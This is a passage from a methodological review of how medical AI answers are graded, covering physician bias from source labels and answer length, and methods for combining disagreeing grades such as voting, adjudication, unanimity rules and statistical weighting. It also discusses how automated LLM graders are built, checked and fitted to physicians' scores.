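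Source labels do not affect all ratings equally. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, randomly told 100 members of the public that medical answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI help. The labels made little difference to most ratings. People did trust accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them, but the label had no detectable effect on their trust in inaccurate ones.

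These experiments tested members of the public, and physicians may react differently. Shekar and colleagues also asked physicians to grade 150 answers from GPT-3 and 150 from doctors on a health website. Six physicians who didn't know the sources rated the two sets about equally for accuracy, strength and completeness. Three who did know rated the AI answers lower on every measure.

This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because different physicians graded in each condition. The three who knew the sources had also graded the AI answers earlier, when their job was to decide which ones were inaccurate, and scored the doctors' answers afterwards. The results would look the same if these three simply disliked GPT-3's way of answering. The very small p-values don't rule this out, because they reflect the large number of answers and not the small number of physicians.

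A newer trial used the same physicians throughout and found no difference between their unblinded and blinded ratings of AI answers. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five hospital physicians put their own clinical questions to three AI systems and rated the answers. They later submitted new questions and rated the replies without knowing which came from the AI systems and which from a human researcher. The median rating of the AI answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90).

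The stages also differed in ways other than blinding. In the first, the physicians could ask up to ten follow-up questions, while in the second, researchers did the prompting and gave all the replies a similar layout, length and style. Physicians might be more satisfied with answers they had shaped themselves but less satisfied with answers they knew came from an AI, and these effects could cancel out. The researchers calculated that the trial could also have missed differences of up to a quarter or half a point.

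Neither trial gave physicians identical answers with randomly assigned labels, a test that would settle the question. Until someone runs it, the evidence that knowing the source leads physicians to give lower scores is suggestive but weak. The question also matters for oversight experiments, because their judges may know they are assessing an AI's work.

Graders' beliefs about who wrote an answer can be associated with large differences in scores even when those beliefs are wrong. In the Swedish study, the clinicians' guesses were no better than chance, but they gave answers they attributed to an expert an average of 4.12 out of 5 for emotional empathy, compared with 2.42 for answers they attributed to AI. And 94% of the time, they preferred the answer they believed an expert had written. Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as bias in favour of experts. The clinicians' impressions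 could equally have shaped their guesses, since a clinician who finds an answer cold or shallow may conclude that a machine wrote it. A study could separate these explanations by labelling answers as expert or AI at random instead of asking clinicians to guess.

### Preferring long and tidy answers

Even perfect blinding hides only the source of an answer, so graders can still be swayed by its length and layout. Suppose a doctor tells the man with swollen ankles, in two sentences, to keep taking his tablets, book a review and come in the same day if he gets breathless. A chatbot gives the same advice in 200 words under four headings. A grader who doesn't suspect that AI is involved may still score the chatbot's answer higher because it looks more thorough.

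*A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality* (Fujiki, Kodera and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of five cardiologists with those of a version of GPT-4 that had been given the Japanese guidelines on cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. Three other cardiologists, who did not know that AI was involved, preferred the model's answer in 83.6% of comparisons. Its answers were much longer, and 84.5% of them contained a bulleted or numbered list, compared with 4.2% of the cardiologists' answers.

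Fujiki and colleagues acknowledge that presentation may explain part of the preference and may also have revealed the source. They did not ask the graders to guess the source, so the lists could have affected the scores because graders recognised the model, because they liked tidy answers, or because organised advice is more useful to a busy doctor. Preferences also varied among ten non-specialist physicians who judged the same pairs, with individuals choosing the model in 31% to 97% of comparisons.

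In the orthodontic study, longer answers tended to get higher scores even though graders couldn't name the model. Across the study, the correlation between an answer's length and its total score was 0.75. Gemini's English answers averaged 547 words, about twice as many as Claude's 265 or GPT-4o's 288. Gemini also had the highest average score, at 4.04 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for Claude and 3.86 for GPT-4o. After Ozcan and Allaf adjusted for length, Gemini's total score was slightly lower than the others'.

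The adjustment probably overcorrects. A longer answer may cover more of what the patient asked, and comprehensiveness was one of the six qualities the orthodontists scored, so some of the extra credit was deserved. The adjustment also relies on an estimate of how Gemini would have scored at lengths it rarely produced, because it usually wrote much more than the other models. It is safer to conclude that the unadjusted ranking doesn't show whether a model scored higher because its advice was better or because it gave more of it.

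Graders don't always reward length. In Hannover, ChatGPT's answers were more than twice as long as the physicians' and lost almost every comparison. Those graders were judging advice for other health professionals, and under their definition of quality, irrelevant or redundant material counted against an answer. A rubric that penalises padding may reduce the preference for longer answers. Automated graders may need a similar rubric, since earlier work cited in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) suggests that they favour AI-written answers partly for their length and style.

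### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to ask graders to guess the source after they finish scoring. If they guess first, they will look for signs of AI as they score. *Can AI Write MCQs?*, a study of nursing exam questions, kept the guesses separate from the ratings for this reason. Researchers should also report how often graders answered "can't tell" and how often they misidentified each source. A single accuracy figure can be misleading when more items come from one source than another. In Mehta and colleagues' study, a grader who answered "student" every time would have been right 71% of the time.

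Graders from outside the research team are less likely to know what the researchers hope to find, but using them takes time and money. Mehta and colleagues paid each expert $100 for about half an hour's grading, and say the time required prevented them from using a larger sample. The Hannover researchers argue that only people directly involved in their study had the necessary range of expertise. That seems doubtful, since pharmacologists at another hospital could probably have graded the study's 70 questions about medicines.

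Matching the answers' length and format is the most direct remedy for both faults, but it also changes the test most. AMIE's first seven diagnoses included the correct one for 90% of the clinic's patients, and its first three for only 75%, so cutting its list to match a clinician's shorter one could remove the correct diagnosis. In the emergency department experiment, a physician checked 100 disguised lists and found only one that the software had turned from a list of diagnoses into a list of tests. But the disguise also removed all the reasoning, so the graders could not tell a well-argued diagnosis from a lucky guess.

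For advice to patients, the wording is part of what researchers want to test. If they shorten a chatbot's 200-word answer about swollen ankles to match a doctor's two sentences, they have to decide whether to keep the warning about breathlessness. If they ask the doctor to write 200 words, they no longer test what doctors normally send. They could instead give the model a word limit before it answers, so that it still chooses the content, but most patients wouldn't give that instruction.

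A study could have separate groups of graders score the original answers and the matched versions. Scores for the originals show how physicians rate what a patient would read, and the difference between the two sets of scores estimates how much length and layout contributed. This would roughly double the grading, so researchers might do it for only a sample of the questions.

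## What studies do with split grades

Suppose three physicians, A, B and C, grade five answers from one model on a scale of 1 to 5, where 3 or more is a pass. The first answer is the reply to the man whose ankles swell on amlodipine.

| Answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (amlodipine) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The physicians all pass answer 2 and all fail answer 4, but they split on the other three. The model's pass rate ranges from 20% to 80%, depending on how the researchers combine these grades.

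| Method | Amlodipine answer | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Pass (3.3) | 3 of 5 |
| Majority vote | Pass | 3 of 5 |
| Discussion to consensus | Depends on who persuades whom | 1 to 4 of 5 |
| Third grader (C settles splits between A and B) | Pass | 3 of 5 |
| Discarding split cases | Left out | 1 of 2 |
| Unanimity needed to pass | Fail | 1 of 5 |
| Unanimity needed to fail | Pass | 4 of 5 |
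| Statistical weighting | Depends on the weights | 3 of 5 or 1 of 5 |
| Keeping the whole distribution | Two of three physicians pass it | 8 of 15 grades |

### Averages and majority votes

Averaging treats every step on the scale as equal and assumes that the physicians' errors cancel out. It also hides how far apart their grades were. Physician B thought Answer 5 was excellent and C gave it the lowest possible grade, yet it averages 3.0, the same as an answer that all three physicians found mediocre.

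With few graders and few answers, grading errors may not average out. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) had two experts rate work by AI agents with and without an added set of skills. Work done with the skills scored 0.39 points higher on average, but the two experts' ratings of the same piece of work differed by an average of 0.67 points. A larger sample could have reliably detected a 0.39-point improvement despite that disagreement. In this sample, the intraclass correlation for a single rating was −0.15, so the ratings gave almost no information about which pieces of work were better, and the researchers treated the averages as descriptive only.

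A majority vote ignores how strongly each physician feels and counts only which side has more support. Its appeal comes from a simple calculation. Suppose that each of three graders is right 80% of the time about whether an answer passes, and that they make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

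If three physicians are each right 80% of the time and make errors independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. But physicians read the same textbooks and may all overlook the same problem. Suppose that in half of the cases all three share one judgment, which is right 80% of the time. A vote adds nothing in those cases, so the majority's accuracy falls to 0.5 × 89.6% + 0.5 × 80%, or 84.8%.

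| | Independent graders | One shared judgment in half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| Two given graders agree | 68% | 84% |
| All three agree | 52% | 76% |
| Unanimous verdict is right | 98.5% | 86.3% |

When graders make the same mistakes, they agree more often, so the panel looks more reliable even though its labels are less accurate. Adding graders helps only with the mistakes they don't share. If each grader were right 80% of the time, the majority of nine independent graders would be right 98% of the time. If the graders all shared one judgment in half the cases, that figure would fall to 89%, and adding more graders could not raise it above 90%.

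A majority vote of experts can be only slightly more accurate than its members. In *Cooperation between artificial intelligence and endoscopists for diagnosing invasion depth*, four expert endoscopists judged from images how deeply early stomach cancers had grown. Individually, they were right 64.8% to 71.8% of the time, while majority votes of three were right 66.8% to 72.6%, depending on which three voted. The members of the best trio averaged 69.1%, and their majority vote would have been right about 77% of the time instead of 72.6% if their mistakes had been independent.

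*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined skin images that both AI models and dermatologists tended to misclassify. The dermatologists' agreement with the reference labels, measured by kappa, was 0.61 on ordinary images and 0.08 on the difficult ones. Their agreement with one another fell less, from 0.456 to 0.275 on a version of kappa for several graders. If the reference labels are right, the dermatologists were probably making some of the same mistakes as one another on the difficult images, and a vote would have recorded those mistakes as the correct labels.

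Votes can also tie. In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six dermatopathologists decided whether each of 73 skin samples showed a wart or squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. They were unanimous on 43 and split three to three on five. In four others, most chose wart although the original label was cancer. Calling a cancer a wart is clearly worse for the patient than the reverse, but a majority vote gives both mistakes equal weight.

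### Discussion and third graders

Discussion can correct an oversight. If C failed the amlodipine answer because she missed the sentence about breathlessness, A can point to it, and if A and B never considered heart failure, C can explain why it matters. But physicians may also defer to a senior or more confident colleague, and the final label doesn't show whether they did. In the invented set, one answer passes if the others always defer to C, and four pass if they always defer to B.

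In *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* (Gökmen, Maden and Zengin, 2026), two surgeons graded 240 ChatGPT answers and settled their disagreements by discussion, with a third surgeon available if they could not agree. The rubric gave 1 point for urgency if an answer recognised the concern without clearly stating how urgent it was, and 2 points if it did both. That distinction is close to the disagreement over the amlodipine answer. The researchers calculated reliability from the ratings made before discussion, which is good practice because agreement afterwards is guaranteed.

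In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, five experts discussed 110 images until they all agreed on each diagnosis, and the researchers did not keep the individual opinions. Nobody can now tell which diagnoses were contested, or check whether ChatGPT's mistakes were concentrated among them.

Adding a third grader costs less than using a full panel because she reads only the answers on which the first two graders disagree. If she grades independently, the result on a pass-or-fail question is the same as a majority vote of three. The physicians who grade first still determine which objections the study records. If A and B grade the amlodipine answer first, they both pass it, so C never sees it and the study doesn't record any objection C has.

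The physician who settles a split grade often sees the earlier grades. In *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* (Jiang, Sun and Chen, 2026), two gastroenterologists rated 120 answers to patient questions. A third saw both ratings and set the final score wherever they differed. The final labels marked 16 answers as containing factual inaccuracies. Kappa between the first two physicians on this question was 0.592. If each of them flagged about 16 answers, they would have disagreed on about 11, and the third physician's decisions could have put the total anywhere from about 10 to about 22.

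An adjudicator who sees the earlier grades may also simply follow them. In *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification* (Onur, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026), three anaesthesiologists judged from ultrasound images whether a local anaesthetic had spread properly. A senior colleague then reviewed the images and the three judgments before choosing the final label. The colleague did not record a label before seeing the judgments, so nobody can tell how much they influenced the choice.

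The three anaesthesiologists scored 76.9% to 91.9% against the final labels, and five AI systems scored 44.6% to 66.9%. But the anaesthesiologists' judgments helped determine those labels, and Onur and colleagues say the comparison therefore can't establish that the anaesthesiologists were more accurate. They also tried using the majority's choice as the label, but this is not an independent check because it relies on the same three judgments.

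### How adjudication hides disagreement

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to the Japanese health system. Two physicians independently judged whether an answer to each consultation met each criterion. When they disagreed, a group of the paper's authors, led by the physicians among them, decided the grade. Eight physicians shared the grading, so "physician A" and "physician B" mean the two graders of each case rather than two particular people.

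| Comparison | F1 |
|---|---|
| Physician A with physician B | 0.756 |
| Adjudicated labels with physician A | 0.858 |
| Adjudicated labels with physician B | 0.898 |

The adjudicated labels seem to match the physicians much better than the physicians match each other because of how the method works. The label matches both A and B when they agree, and must match exactly one of them when they split on whether an answer meets a criterion. Their rates of agreement with the label must therefore add up to 1 plus their rate of agreement with each other. F1 behaves almost the same way here because the physicians marked about half of the criteria as met, and 0.858 + 0.898 is indeed 1.756.

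If the adjudicators had flipped a coin for every split, their average match with the two physicians would still have been about 0.878. The higher figures therefore show only that the adjudicators sided with B in about 58% of the splits and with A in about 42%, and are not evidence that they chose correctly.

The physicians disagreed often enough to affect the results. They split on about a quarter of the criteria, and their total scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.235, where 1 is full marks. After adjudication, each answer has one score, so the labels no longer show this difference. Hisada and colleagues do publish the agreement between the original grades, so readers can see how much the physicians disagreed.

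Disagreement can also end up in the rubric. In one HealthBench conversation, a breastfeeding mother asks about the timing of her antidepressant. One criterion takes away 10 points for recommending specific changes, such as skipping a dose, without advising her to consult her psychiatrist. Another adds 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip a dose if she feels increasingly tired. The same advice could meet both criteria. Hisada and colleagues attribute the contradiction to combining criteria from several physicians. Their reviewers resolved it by changing the 7 points to −10.

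### Discarding cases

Some researchers keep only the cases on which physicians agree. Their labels are easier to defend, but their results apply only to cases like the ones they kept. In the invented set, discarding the split cases leaves one pass and one fail, so the amlodipine answer and its mild warning no longer affect the model's score.

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) began with 716 cases that three dermatologists had reviewed and kept the 318 whose images all three considered good enough to grade. Excluding unusable photographs is reasonable, but this rule also excludes any that one dermatologist found too unclear and the other two were willing to diagnose. A phone app would receive such photographs too, so its accuracy in use could be lower than in the test.

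A study that discards split grades also keeps a mislabeled case if all three physicians miss a wrong dose, but drops the case if one of them notices the error.

### NOHARM and the unanimity rule

NOHARM, a test of whether AI advice could harm patients, combines several of these methods. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) based the test on 100 real questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They included a case only if all the specialist reviewers approved it and its recommendations.

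Eight language models then suggested actions a doctor might take in each case, some sensible and some harmful, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a drug. The researchers merged duplicates, which left 4,249 actions. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action without seeing each other's ratings, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

The physicians used a nine-point scale that combines two existing systems. Raters using the RAND/UCLA method judge whether an action's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. World Health Organization definitions describe how serious a harm would be. Each score therefore reflects both whether a doctor should take the action and how bad a mistake would be.

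| Rating | Verdict | Possible harm from a mistake | Weight in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Recommend | Severe if left out | 24 |
| 8 | Recommend | Moderate if left out | 8 |
| 7 | Recommend | Mild if left out | 1 |
| 4–6 | Uncertain | None counted | ⅓ |
| 3 | Do not recommend | Mild if carried out | 1 |
| 2 | Do not recommend | Moderate if carried out | 8 |
| 1 | Do not recommend | Severe if carried out | 24 |

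Wu and colleagues call the three ratings concordant if they fall within a three-point range, such as 7, 8 and 9. By this rule, 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions had concordant ratings. This is strong evidence that the physicians agreed about whether to take these actions, but weaker evidence that they agreed about severity. If three physicians agreed that an action was appropriate and then each chose 7, 8 or 9 at random, their ratings would always be concordant, even though a 9 carries 24 times the weight of a 7.

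A stricter measure of agreement is more informative about severity. In 84% of cases, all three ratings matched, or two matched and the third was one point away. Raters choosing at random between 7, 8 and 9 would agree this closely only 56% of the time. Both the stricter and the looser measure leave out actions in the uncertain band, where many of the sharpest disagreements may be, because ratings as far apart as 2, 5 and 8 can average 5.

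Wu and colleagues counted a harm as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. If two physicians rated the omission of an action as severe and the third as moderate, it counted as moderate, with a weight of 8 instead of 24. They chose this rule because judgments of severe harm are noisy and carry the most weight. The rule keeps a single physician from making an error count as severe, but it also allows a single physician to overrule two who rated it severe. If each physician independently recognised a truly severe harm 80% of the time, all three would do so only 51% of the time.

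The reported rates of severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases across 20 language models and four clinical AI tools. Replacing the unanimity rule with a majority vote could not lower these rates, because any action that all three physicians consider severe also has a majority. It might also change the ranking of the systems.

A hypothetical doctor who did nothing, and so omitted every recommended action, would risk severe harm in 37% of cases. Only about 37% of cases therefore contain an action whose omission all three physicians considered severe. In the rest, an AI system could cause severe harm only by recommending something dangerous. Although the weakest system's severe harm rate was only 24.6% across all cases, it probably missed a critical action in more than half of the cases that had one, because more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

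Other choices raise the rates of severe harm. A case counts as severe if the advice contains at least one severe error, and the automated grader often marked advice as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it. An answer to a difficult case can therefore recommend most of the right actions and still count as severely harmful.

The neutral middle band mostly helps systems that recommend many actions. The physicians were told to consider only medical harm to the patient and ignore cost, and Wu and colleagues say that many wasteful actions fall in this band. A system that orders several unnecessary tests may therefore add no harm while improving its chance of including the critical one. The unnecessary tests slightly lower its overall score. Adding a penalty for long answers barely changed the ranking.

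The weights of 1, 8 and 24 came from a search for values that kept the ranking stable, so they don't mean that physicians consider a severe harm 24 times as bad as a mild one. Wu and colleagues also warn against treating the harm rates as estimates of how often real patients would be harmed. NOHARM is more useful for comparing systems under the same rules than for estimating how dangerous any one of them is.

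### Weighting the graders

Majority votes give a careful specialist and a careless colleague equal influence. The statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to weight graders in 1979, without needing an answer key. It works in a loop:

1. Give each answer a provisional label, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate how often each grader is right by comparing the grades with these labels.
3. Work out the labels again, giving more weight to graders who seem more accurate.
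4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

The full method estimates separate error rates for each type of answer, because a physician may be good at recognising safe answers and poor at spotting dangerous ones. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) describes a related method, STAPLE, which is widely used for medical images. STAPLE combines several experts' outlines of, for example, a mole, and weights each expert by estimated sensitivity and specificity.

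In the invented set, A agrees with the majority on all five answers, B on four and C on three. A simple version of the loop would give C the least weight, so the amlodipine answer would still pass. Five answers are far too few for reliable weights, but even with more data, physicians would be scored by how well they agree with the others, so someone who correctly notices a danger that her colleagues keep missing would look inaccurate.

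Outside evidence can reverse the result. Suppose earlier cases with known outcomes showed that C was right 95% of the time, and A and B 70% each. C's vote to fail the answer multiplies the odds of failure by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. A's and B's votes to pass it each multiply the odds of a pass by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, for a combined factor of about 5.4. If a pass and a fail were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the answer should fail is 19 ÷ (19 + 5.4), or about 78%. C's vote outweighs the other two, and only one of the five answers passes. But written advice rarely has a known outcome, so researchers usually have to estimate graders' accuracy from their agreement with one another.

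### Keeping the whole distribution

Researchers can also keep the split, recording that two of three physicians passed the amlodipine answer. *The problem with the 'truth'*, on diagnosing endometriosis with AI, argues for this kind of label because experts often describe degrees of suspicion instead of a definite yes or no. According to *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025), researchers still usually reduce several opinions to one label, although some versions of the standard accuracy measures accept probabilities. The paper also cites earlier work in which the ranking of image-analysis systems changed with the choice of experts and the method of combining their opinions.

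Even a distribution can lose information if researchers average too early. In *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, two specialists assigned probabilities to up to three diagnoses, and the researchers averaged those probabilities. If one specialist gives a diagnosis 90% and the other gives it 10%, the average is 50%, the same as when both give it 50%. Averaging therefore hides the difference between shared doubt and a disagreement that more evidence or discussion might settle.

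Three graders are a small sample of the profession. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) try to account for this in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*. They separate annotation uncertainty, which comes from having few or unreliable graders, from inherent uncertainty, which remains because a photograph or short report doesn't contain enough information. More or better-trained graders can reduce annotation uncertainty but not inherent uncertainty.

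A simplified version works for pass-or-fail grades. Suppose the researchers consider every possible pass rate among physicians equally likely before they see any grades. After two passes and one fail for the amlodipine answer, there is a 69% chance that most physicians would pass it. For answer 2, which all three physicians passed, the chance is still only 94%. Stutz and colleagues call these percentages annotation certainty.

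The researchers must also decide how far to trust each grade. Treating each one as if three physicians had given it raises certainty about the amlodipine answer from 69% to 83%. Stutz and colleagues say the right level of trust is hard to determine, so they report results for a range of levels. To score an AI system, they generate many sets of labels that are plausible given the experts' opinions and calculate how often the system's answer matches them.

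Stutz and colleagues applied their method to photographs of skin conditions, for which dermatologists had ranked several possible diagnoses. They found that an earlier method, which combined the rankings and treated the top diagnosis as correct, severely overestimated performance. Results changed by several percentage points depending on how much they trusted the dermatologists, enough to affect which AI model looked best. In a standard set of 10,000 everyday photographs, by contrast, certainty about the correct label fell below 99% for only 178.

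The method assumes that graders make their mistakes independently, so it will understate the uncertainty when they make the same mistake. Stutz and colleagues also acknowledge that it has difficulty separating its two kinds of uncertainty. When three dermatologists disagree, the photograph may be ambiguous or one of them may have been careless.

### Comparing a model with several physicians

Another approach does without a reference label. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, had seven physicians read 360 medical chats and list three possible diagnoses for each. They then measured how well each AI model agreed with the physicians, relative to how well the physicians agreed with each other:

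Relative agreement = (average agreement between the model and each physician) ÷ (average agreement between pairs of physicians)

A value above 1 means the model agrees with the physicians more than they agree with each other. On one measure, two lists of diagnoses agree if they have at least one in common. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.16 on this measure, GPT-4o 1.13 and Llama-405B 0.92. These models are now old, but the method would work just as well with new ones.

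Kopanichuk and colleagues also propose an "optimistic" version, which divides the model's best match with any physician by the worst match between two physicians. They suggest that a model scoring above 1 deserves a place among the experts. This standard is very easy to meet, because one unusual physician makes it easier for every model to pass. All eight models passed when judged on their first diagnosis, and six passed when judged on three.

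A high value on either version does not show that a model is right. In the example of graders who are right 80% of the time, independent graders agree with each other in 68% of cases. A perfect model would agree with each of them in 80%, so its relative agreement would be 1.18. If the graders shared one judgment in half the cases, they would agree 84% of the time, and the perfect model would score only 0.95, lower than a model that made the same mistakes as the physicians.

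The study could have tested whether DeepSeek-V3 scored above 1 because it was more accurate or because it tended to choose popular diagnoses. In half of the chats, an expert played a patient with a disease chosen in advance, so the researchers could have compared the models' and physicians' diagnoses with that disease.

### A clinic must still act on one answer

The usual objection to these methods is that a clinic can't act on a distribution of grades. It has to tell the man with swollen ankles either to come in today if he becomes breathless or to call for an appointment. It therefore has to choose between the physicians' views, and a study that refuses to choose may be of little use to the people treating him.

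This is a good argument for having a decision rule, but the rule doesn't have to be a majority vote. The clinic can weigh the consequences. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that C is right and the warning needs to be more urgent. The stronger warning is then worth giving if missing a real emergency is more than twice as bad as causing an unnecessary visit. Most clinics would probably think it is, so they would follow C even though she is outvoted. The share of physicians who are worried is only a rough guide to the chance that C is right, and an even weaker guide to the man's chance of having heart failure.

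Unlike a consultation, an evaluation has no patient to treat, so researchers can publish both a single score, calculated with a rule they chose before seeing the results, and every physician's original grades. A clinic that fears missed emergencies more than unnecessary visits could then rescore the same answers with a stricter rule, without asking physicians to grade them again.

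## Automated graders fitted to physicians

Cost is one reason researchers use automated graders. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on patient records from a South African public hospital, which required more than 10,000 scores. Panels of two specialists cost about $40 per case, so the specialists scored only one model's diagnosis for each of 300 patients. Three language models scored the rest.

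### Building and checking an automated grader

In the simplest design, researchers give a language model the patient's question, an answer and the rubric, and ask for a score in a machine-readable format. For the amlodipine answer, the model might receive the criterion about seeking urgent help for breathlessness and return "met" or "not met" with a one-sentence explanation.

Wu and colleagues built a multi-step grader for NOHARM. One model picks out the actions that an answer recommends and matches them to the list for that case, and a second model checks the matches. The researchers compared the results with 1,410 labels from three physicians. Average kappa was 0.804 between the system and the physicians, and 0.784 between the physicians themselves. The comparison is fair because both figures describe agreement between individuals, but a gap of 0.02 is too small to show that the system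 is better. The task is also narrow, because the system only has to decide whether an answer recommends an action, such as a urine test. Specialists had already decided whether the patient needed the test and how much harm leaving it out could do.

If an automated grader's scores don't match the physicians', researchers can rewrite its instructions, adjust its scores with a formula or train it on physicians' grades. In *AI CONSILIUM*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had six physicians grade AI-written second opinions from 0 to 3 on several criteria, then used a search program to try 25 new versions of the grader's instructions for each criterion. On cases not used in the search, the grader's scores differed from the physicians' by an average of 0.78 points with the new instructions, compared with 0.86 with no extra instructions.

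The gain was uneven across criteria. Compared with the best starting instructions, the error fell from 1.22 to 0.63 for factual accuracy and from 0.89 to 0.50 for management, but rose from 1.00 to 1.07 for safety. For the quality of the final conclusion, it stayed at 1.67, which is very poor, since a grader that gave every answer 1.5 could never be more than 1.5 points off. That figure may include penalties for replies without a usable score. The overall average doesn't show which criteria the grader handles well, which anyone using it would need to know.

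Buckley and colleagues suggest starting with 50 to 100 answers that at least two physicians have graded. Some should come from weak models, because a grader learns little about recognising bad answers from a set of mostly good ones. Researchers should then test the grader on held-out cases, and repeat the test for each new task.

### Agreeing with physicians as well as they agree with each other

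Many studies conclude that their automated grader agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. The comparison is often uneven, because researchers compare the grader with the physicians' consensus but compare physicians with one another. If physicians are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, any two of them agree 68% of the time. An automated grader that is also right 80% of the time would agree with the majority of nine physicians 79% of the time, so it would appear 11 points better than a physician despite being equally accurate.

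Philipp and colleagues avoided this problem in MedQADE, the German test with ten physicians. They compared nine automated graders with the majority of all ten physicians, and each physician with the majority of the other nine. The best automated grader, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694, compared with 0.709 for the average physician. The worst, Gemma 3 4B, had 0.327. Two automated graders would have beaten the physicians if the standard had been the kappa of 0.612 between pairs of physicians, but none did on this fairer comparison. It may still slightly favour the physicians, who could skip answers they felt unqualified to judge, while Gemini 3 Flash graded everything.

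The mismatch can also arise with adjudicated labels. For their Japanese version of HealthBench, Hisada and colleagues used the F1 between two physicians, 0.756, as the baseline for automated graders. But they compared the graders with adjudicated labels, and the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 on that comparison. A grader scoring 0.80 would exceed the baseline but match the labels less well than either physician.

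Some studies use an even easier standard, agreement with at least one expert, which becomes easier to meet the more the experts disagree. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found that automated graders agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time across 13 studies. One grader it describes agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

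In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians judged answers to 159 questions, and the researchers compared each physician with a reference built from the other two. This reference was sound, but the automated grader's pass mark was generous. The grader passed if its macro F1 reached the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% interval included their average. A small sample widens the interval, which makes the second rule easier to meet. All the answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In *ClinConsensus*, agreement between two groups of physicians was low (macro F1 below 0.6) on 5% to 7% of cases for three models and on more than 28% for two others. A grader that performs well on one model's answers may therefore do worse on another's.

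Researchers often combine several automated graders into a "jury" by averaging their scores or taking a vote. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) compared a ten-model jury with a majority vote of seven physicians on whether summaries of patients' records contained particular facts. Kappa with the physicians' majority was 0.81 for the jury and 0.67 for a single physician, with overlapping intervals. Ten pooled votes should contain fewer random errors than one physician's judgment, so a second panel of physicians would have been a better comparison.

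Bedi and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.47 between MedHELM's three-member jury and clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians, and describe the jury as a valid stand-in for clinician raters. The data are too weak for that conclusion. The interval for the jury's correlation runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The jury agreed with clinicians more than they agreed with each other on replies to patients (0.63 against 0.52), but less on clinical notes (0.31 against 0.46). BERTScore, which measures how similar a text is to a reference text and makes no medical judgment, also exceeded the agreement between clinicians, with 0.44, so exceeding it is poor evidence that a grader can judge medical advice.

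In a fair comparison, an automated grader can agree with physicians more than they agree with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Google's Gemma-4-31B as a grader on the HealthBench cases that physicians had graded. Its macro F1 with individual physicians was 0.698, compared with 0.672 between physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas report 0.709 for GPT-4.1, HealthBench's own grader. The two automated graders therefore match physicians about equally well, but they can score the same model differently. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria in *MeditronFO* than OpenAI had reported using GPT-4.1, but higher on the full benchmark. Because these differences go in opposite directions, no single correction could make the two sets of scores comparable.

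### Training a grader on a few cases

Buckley and colleagues released PrecepTron in September 2026. For the project, they assembled 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models in seven studies.

The researchers first had three leading models grade with the published rubrics, without training them on physicians' scores. The models disagreed with the physicians and with each other. On a 19-point test of diagnostic reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an average score of 74%, the same as the physicians, but GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 57%. No model was consistently strict. Claude was the strictest of the three on the *New England Journal of Medicine* puzzles, where it gave an average of 71% and the physicians gave 88%, but the most lenient on emergency department cases, where it gave 82% and the physicians gave 78%.

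The researchers then trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware, so patient records can stay on site. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Training used only 2 to 46 cases per task, but each case could supply many examples. The two diagnostic reasoning cases, for example, came with 93 graded answers.

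Most of the physicians' scores were high, so the researchers repeated examples with the rarer low and middle scores during training. Without this step, the model tended to give the most common scores, and its kappa on consultation notes was 0.51 instead of 0.72, although its accuracy was similar. Putting five graded examples in the prompt did not work as well as training, and it lowered accuracy on the same notes from 76% to 67%.

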